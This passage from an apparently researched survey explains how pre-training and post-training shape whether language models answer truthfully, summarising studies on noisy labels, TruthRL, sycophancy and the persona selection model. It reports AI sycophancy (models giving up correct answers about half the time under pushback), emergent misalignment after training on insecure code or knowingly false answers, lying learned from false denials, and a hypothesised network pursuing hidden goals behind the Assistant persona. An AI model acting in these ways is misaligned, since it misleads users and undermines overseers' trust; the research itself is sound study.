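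Krestnikov worked alone, and no other group appears to have repeated the work. The main result is based on small networks. The models with more than a billion parameters were trained at most twice per condition and processed less than half of their training text. The network design may also matter. All the larger models used the design of Qwen3, a recent open model. One with the older GPT-2 design and 413 million parameters had a share of only 51.2% against random errors, too close to 50% to show a preference.

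### Random and systematic errors in other experiments

Other researchers have independently found that networks copy predictable errors more readily than unpredictable ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained classifiers to judge answers to science questions from the activations of a model in the GPT-4 family. Some of the training labels were wrong. Each answer was either correct or incorrect, so a label could be wrong in only one way.

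In one version, the wrong labels came from a weaker classifier that used only some of the stronger one's features, so its mistakes were easy to imitate. The stronger classifier copied them and was little more accurate than the weaker one. In another version, the same proportion of labels was wrong at random, and the trained classifier was considerably more accurate than its labels. When the researchers added random errors to the weaker classifier's labels, the stronger one removed most of the random errors but kept the systematic ones. Most labels were correct, unlike in Krestnikov's experiments, so these results don't show whether a model would favor correct answers if false ones were equally common.

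A similar difference appears when models learn addition. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trained a model on its own answers to progressively longer sums. The model performed worse than models trained on answers that were about as accurate but had random errors. Random noise in ordinary text also seems to do little damage. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) reports that 5% noise raised next-token loss by only 0.2%, and that training did not collapse even at 20%. However, next-token loss doesn't measure whether a model prefers true claims.

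A network can learn the correct rule without using it in its answers. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113). They replaced up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones. With 80% replaced, the networks memorised the wrong answers and did badly on new sums. But the weights of each unit contained a regular wave, as they do in networks trained on correct answers. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each unit, the networks solved new sums almost perfectly.

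The correct answer still appeared 20% of the time, while each of the 112 possible wrong answers appeared only about 0.7% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that the network would recover the truth if the 80% of answers that were wrong all followed a different rule.

*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in small language models trained on four-digit addition with 5% of the answers wrong. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct sum for almost all the problems with wrong training answers, although it had never been shown those sums. It began to memorise the wrong answers only after about 5,000 steps. Liu and Lu instead found that their networks memorised wrong answers slightly faster than correct ones at the start. Those networks were simpler and processed the entire training set at every step, which may explain the difference.

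Memorising the errors did not erase the correct calculation. Du and colleagues decoded their four-layer model layer by layer, as Churina and colleagues did with theirs. On problems with memorised wrong answers, decoding the second-to-last stage they examined gave the first digit of the correct sum about half of the time and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. In the final layer, the memorised digit had almost completely replaced the correct one.

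Even the memorised wrong answers depended on the general rule the model used to find correct ones. In a second task, the model had to combine two facts, such as who Adam's mentor is and whom that mentor has a crush on. Some of the training answers were wrong, and the model could have memorised these without working out who the mentor was. But when the researchers removed the mentor's identity from its activations, it became much less likely to give the memorised wrong answer. The model was therefore still identifying the correct mentor when it gave a false answer.

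## 2022–2026: how post-training makes truthful answers the default

The experiments with faulty addition show that a network can compute a correct sum internally and still output a wrong one. A base model does something similar when it continues a conspiracy article. In an InfoWars piece about vaccines, the most probable next sentence is another false claim, and pre-training rewards the model for predicting it. If the model represents the article's claims as false, this only helps it predict more false claims.

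*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that developers place each question in a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's turns. Even a base model can do this roughly if the prompt begins with examples, such as the fourteen conversations with a helpful Assistant that Askell and colleagues used in 2021. After a prompt like that, an accurate reply is a likely continuation, because people who answer questions helpfully usually try to answer them correctly. Post-training makes accurate replies more likely without the examples.

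Much of the change depends on the dialogue format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue markers, it continued them as if they were part of a computer file. But some changes carry over outside dialogue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when a plain document began to list instructions for making anthrax. A conspiracy article is far less dangerous, so an assistant might still continue one given as a plain document, even if it would correct the same claims in a conversation.

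### What each stage of post-training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pre-training, but on chosen replies. The model becomes more likely to write like whoever wrote them, and those writers usually tried to be accurate. The loss function doesn't account for whether the model has already stored the facts in a reply, so if every example gives an answer, the model learns to answer even when it has no stored facts to rely on.

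In training on human ratings, a rater picks the better of two replies to the same prompt. Developers then either train a second model to predict these choices and use its scores to reward the language model, or train the language model directly on the choices, a method called direct preference optimisation. Both methods reinforce truthful answers only to the extent that raters recognise them and prefer them to more pleasing false ones.

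Reinforcement learning can also use questions with known answers. The model writes several replies, a program or another model checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. This rewards correctness directly, but only on questions with checkable answers.

Any of these methods could make a model more accurate either by teaching it facts or by making it use facts it has already stored. The Alpaca experiments suggested the second, since a few true answers improved the model's replies to unrelated questions. Small networks also computed the true and false answers at once. Later experiments tested more directly whether models use stored facts.

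### Bringing out answers the model already had

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three assistant models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without writing out their reasoning. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions, so the training could not have supplied the answers. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models.

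| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 55.9% | 24.8% | 20.5% | 4.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.3% | 26.2% | 25.8% | 4.4% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 57.5% | 25.5% | 21.2% | 4.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | 59.5% | 29.7% | 24.9% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.2% | 39.1% | 27.1% | 4.3% |

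Reinforcement learning helped most on three of the four question sets. On SimpleQA, which contains very hard questions, no method made a difference. The gain on Natural Questions was about as large in a 72-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy rose from 35% to 50%.

To find out where the new correct answers came from, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question from the original models. They then looked at the questions a model had got wrong under greedy decoding before training. Training fixed only 6–13% of these errors when the correct answer had never appeared in the samples, about 52% when it had appeared in 9 to 16 samples, and about 84% when it had appeared in at least 65.

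Yang and colleagues also counted a question as solved if any of several attempts was correct. With one or two attempts, the trained models often did as well as the original models did with 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, the original models could usually produce the same facts. This supports the view that the training helps models select facts they already stored rather than teaching them new ones. However, the 256-attempt result overstates what the original models had stored, because that many guesses will sometimes include the right country or year by luck.

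Reinforcement learning changed which answers the models gave most often, even for facts that it never rewarded. Taking the most common of 32 sampled answers, which filters out scattered errors, improved the original models only slightly, so many correct answers must have been less common than a wrong one before training. The hardest training questions, whose correct answer had not appeared in 128 samples, made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. During training, the model occasionally produced a correct answer to one of these questions, and the reward then made that answer more common.

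*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that training a model on rare facts enabled it to retrieve common facts that it had stored but could not previously produce, even though the two sets involved different kinds of relationship.

### What changes inside the model

If post-training mostly selects from what the base model already learned, the model's internal representation of truth should remain afterward. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with the assistants made from them, using Marks and Tegmark's method of copying activations to locate where each model processed simple facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting maps for the base model and the assistant correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets.

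Truth probes trained on the base model also worked on the assistant. Across six topics, their accuracy was within 4 percentage points of that of probes trained on the assistant itself. For statements about cities, for example, the base model's probe was right 95.9% of the time and the assistant's own probe 94.7%. Adding the base model's truth direction to the assistant's activations changed the assistant's true-or-false answers about as well as adding its own direction did.

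The refusal direction, by contrast, did not transfer well from the base model. Adding the assistant's own refusal direction made it refuse 100% of harmless requests, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. So post-training can create or reshape a direction in the activations, but in these models it left the truth direction largely as it was. Activations copied from the base model nearly always worked in the assistant, but those copied from the assistant often failed in the base model, which suggests that post-training also added new ways of representing facts.

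Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, but it can also damage the model's knowledge of facts it learned earlier. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model trained on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar facts first reached 93% accuracy on other facts it already knew. This accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points as the model began to learn the unfamiliar facts, but did not fall when the training contained only familiar ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) likewise found that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damaged what a model had learned about others in pre-training, while the new facts took longer to learn. Post-training a model on facts it already knows therefore seems safer than using post-training to teach it new ones.

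### Rewarding "I don't know"

Even a model that always selects its best answer may not know the fact in question. If training rewards an admission of uncertainty no more than a wrong answer, guessing is the better policy. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a correct answer a reward of 1, an admission of uncertainty 0, and a wrong answer −1.

If a model earns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it beats "I don't know" only if p is above one half. With an ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know", a guess can never do worse than declining.

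The training method, called group relative policy optimisation, compares several replies to the same question. It calculates an advantage for each one, and makes replies with a positive advantage more probable:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know", both score −1 under the ordinary reward, so neither has an advantage. Under the new reward they score −1 and 0, the average is −0.5, and their advantages are −1 and +1. If the group also contains a correct answer, the model learns to prefer it.

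Wei and colleagues tested models on four sets of questions, once from memory and once with retrieved documents in the prompt. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From memory** | | | |
| Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Ordinary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
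| **With documents** | | | |
| Prompt only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Ordinary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

From memory, training with the ordinary reward produced more correct answers than prompting alone, but also more wrong ones, because the model stopped declining to answer. Compared with the ordinary reward, the TruthRL reward lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points and wrong answers by about 43. An assistant can get below the lower bound on hallucination by declining to answer.

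Access to a search engine does not replace learning when to decline. When the model was only prompted, retrieved documents raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce wrong answers, because the model declined less often. When the model was trained with TruthRL, the documents mostly let it answer correctly where it would otherwise have admitted uncertainty.

These are small models from 2024. Leading assistants store far more, but the tests on Wikipedia facts suggest that they also often fail to retrieve what they have stored.

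### Agreeing with the user

Raters may prefer replies that flatter them or confirm their beliefs, so training on their choices could make a model less truthful. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users sycophancy, and often attribute it to human ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this explanation by testing models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from three open families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training.

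In the first of three tests, a user argued against the model's correct answer to a mathematical or medical question with increasingly forceful objections, and the researchers measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The second measured how often the model agreed with a user's stated opinions on politics, philosophy and language technology. The third measured flattery and excessive tact in personal advice. The table shows the averages for the three families.

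| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After training on preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with an opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flatters in personal advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

On opinions and personal advice, most of the increase in sycophancy came before any preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. The largest later increase, nearly 12 points on opinions in OLMo 3, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers.

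On the first test, which matters most for factual truth, post-training reduced sycophancy on average, but the finished models still abandoned a correct answer about half the time. The comparison with base models is uncertain because base models often write malformed replies. SmolLM3 also had an extra stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. It scored only 24.5% after that stage, and supervised fine-tuning then raised its score to 53.4%.

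Human preferences may still be partly responsible for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues scored the replies in the preference data along a direction associated with sycophancy in each model's activations, and the preferred replies scored higher than the rejected ones in all three model families. Human ratings could also have had an effect earlier, because much of the text for supervised fine-tuning came from leading models that had been trained on human preferences. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested questions that models answered correctly even when the options were swapped, and found that several rounds of a wrong opinion overturned more answers than a single round did.

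### The Assistant as a character

Post-training covers a tiny share of the questions that users ask, so its effects have to generalise. Marks and colleagues explain this with the persona selection model, which extends the ideas about authors and personas discussed earlier. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, in pre-training. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. On this view, training on accurate replies is evidence that the Assistant is knowledgeable and honest, and the model applies these traits to questions that the training never covered.

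Some of the evidence comes from how models generalise. The account predicts that training a model to give a certain reply will make it more like a character who would give that reply. This fits the finding that training on bad medical advice made models misbehave in general. It also fits the results of inoculation prompting. Training a model to write insecure code can make it broadly malicious, but not if the user's request asks for insecure code, because writing it then shows only that the Assistant follows instructions. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

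Evidence also comes from models' internal activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the main direction of variation ran from fantastical characters to ones like an analyst or reviewer, and the model's default character lay close to the analyst end. The researchers found nearly the same direction in the base version of Gemma 2, where it promotes helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches. However, they found it by running the base model on text that the assistant version had written, so the similarity may partly reflect the text. They also found that post-training holds the model only loosely near its default character, since conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's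 own nature, often moved it away.

Marks and colleagues also distinguish between intended and unintended errors. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. They think many odd mistakes by assistants are unintended, because a model can simulate an Assistant that is meant to be accurate but lack the ability to make it so. Training can also cause dishonesty. If developers train a model to falsely deny knowing its system prompt, Marks and colleagues predict that the Assistant will become more willing to lie in general. They recommend training it to say that it can't share the prompt.

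### How complete is the account?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. At one extreme, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while this serves them. At the other, it is a neutral simulator, and all goals belong to the characters it simulates. In between, post-training might build a simple mechanism for switching between characters. For example, a model trained to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics could learn to play an Assistant who lies, or to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the user still gets a false denial even though no character is lying.

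Some of the researchers' observations don't fit a model that only predicts text. They wrote a user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one it dislikes, and ended the text just before the result. The model continued with the result that favoured the task it likes 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, its base model typically split about evenly between the two results. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text written in the user's voice. Post-trained models also contain some new internal features, under 1% of the total in one study. The researchers expect the claim that post-training mainly brings out existing abilities to hold less well as developers do more post-training.

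### Would the model repeat Qwen3's mistakes?

If an assistant only predicts what its character would say, it should repeat that character's errors even when it has the correct answer. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tested this with synthetic document fine-tuning, following the method of Slocum and colleagues. About 20,000 documents stated both that Qwen3 believes a certain claim and that the claim is false. One claim was that lipoic acid does not help a particular enzyme work. The researchers mixed the documents with twice as many ordinary web pages, trained Qwen3-32B on the mixture, and asked it 16 questions, half about what Qwen3 believes and half about the claim itself.

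In different versions of the test, the system prompt told the model that it was Qwen3, told it that it was Claude, asked it to play Qwen3 as faithfully as possible, or gave a long description of Qwen3. Another version had no system prompt. If the documents had simply taught the model the false claim, it should have repeated the claim under every prompt, but if it was predicting what its character would say, it should have repeated it only when answering as Qwen3.

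Under every prompt, the model learned that Qwen3 holds the false belief. The model itself adopted the belief to a moderate extent, and more often when the prompt identified it as Qwen3 than when the prompt named Claude or there was no prompt. The prompt to play Qwen3 had the largest effect. The model adopted false claims much less when they could harm a user, such as one about when a toxic gas can form. When the documents were in the conversation instead of the training data, it never adopted the false belief.

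The pattern did not hold for every claim. After training on documents saying that Qwen3 thinks the Great Wall of China is visible from space, the model repeated this just as often when told it was Claude. It hardly adopted a false claim about haemoglobin, although the claim was harmless. The effect on what the model said it knew was also small. The researchers taught it facts from 2025, but also that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. It then declined to answer because of this cutoff 5% of the time as Qwen3, 2% as Claude and 17% when playing Qwen3.

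The researchers regard this as a negative result, since they had thought a much stronger effect was possible. Even the moderate effect may come from the model treating "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to imitate the character in the documents. The harmful claims may also have been less plausible than the harmless ones. But in most cases the model answered from what it had learned about the world, even though it had also learned that its character believed something else. A truthful character therefore explains only part of why models answer truthfully. The model also has to let that character use what the model knows, which it seems to do by default.

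### Training a model to say what it represents as false

The model in the Qwen3 experiment could avoid the false claim, but in *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained models directly on false answers to harmless questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, the answers ranged from Madrid to the Gulf of Mexico. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level, and further copies on correct answers as controls. They then asked the models unrelated questions that test for harmful or deceptive behaviour.

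In mathematics, the share of misaligned replies rose from 4% at the mildest level to more than 60% at the most extreme, with little loss of general ability. In all four subjects, the lower the probability the original model gave the false answers, the more misaligned the trained model became, with correlations above 0.8 on the main test. The trained models wrote false answers but still gave the true ones a higher probability on multiple-choice questions.

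This could have a simpler explanation. The most extreme answers contradict the model's knowledge, but they also suggest a different character, because someone who puts the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico is probably joking or hostile. A second experiment controlled for this better by using the same false claims in both sets of training answers. The researchers chose 12 recent facts for which the model strongly preferred the true version. They generated one set by telling the model to assert the false version and never admit that it was false, and the other by describing a world in which the false version was true. They removed these instructions before training, so both sets contained only questions and answers.

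For 11 of the 12 facts, answers generated from a coherent world caused less misalignment than the other set of answers. A truth probe showed that models trained on the coherent answers had usually come to represent the false version as true, whereas models trained on the other set often still represented it as false. In the models trained on the other set, misbehavior increased with how strongly they still represented the true version as true (correlation 0.96, excluding one outlier, a claim about Pluto). Models trained on the true versions misbehaved no more than usual.

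The evidence that the conflict itself causes the misbehaviour is limited, because there were only 12 facts and the two sets differed somewhat in wording. But it fits the persona selection model, in which a character who asserts what it believes to be false is a liar, and liars tend to have other bad traits. If so, a developer can't easily train an assistant to be dishonest about one subject without affecting the rest of its character. Filtering the data would not reveal the problem either, since the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false set.

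### Shaping the character during pre-training

Post-training can only select from the characters that pre-training provides. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried to add a suitable one from the start. They wrote a constitution, or list of values, and had a language model write first-person comments reflecting those values on about 10% of the pre-training documents. A special token marked the change of speaker. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text.

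The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One version was trained on the comments throughout pre-training, another on the same comments only in the final phase, and control versions on none. All then had identical post-training in the character's voice. In moral dilemmas involving risky behaviour by an AI system, the model trained on the comments throughout chose the harmful option about 18 percentage points less often than the standard control, and about 19 points less often than the model that received them late. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on a fifth as much text, these differences were only about 2 and 4 points.

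The early comments also changed which values prevailed in the models' choices. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking it. Across such dilemmas, truthfulness and justice ranked highest for models trained with comments throughout pre-training, while learning and creativity ranked highest for the others.

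Post-training had to connect the Assistant to this character. Most of the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared when post-training used ordinary replies instead of ones in the character's voice. But the model did carry over some of what it had learned earlier. Without any post-training examples that cited certain articles of the constitution, it still cited those articles 21% as often as it did after the full post-training, while the control model never cited them.

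The researchers measured choices by comparing the probabilities models gave the two options, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely. The dilemmas spell out what is true, so they test whether a model favours reporting it. A model could do well on them and still answer factual questions incorrectly.
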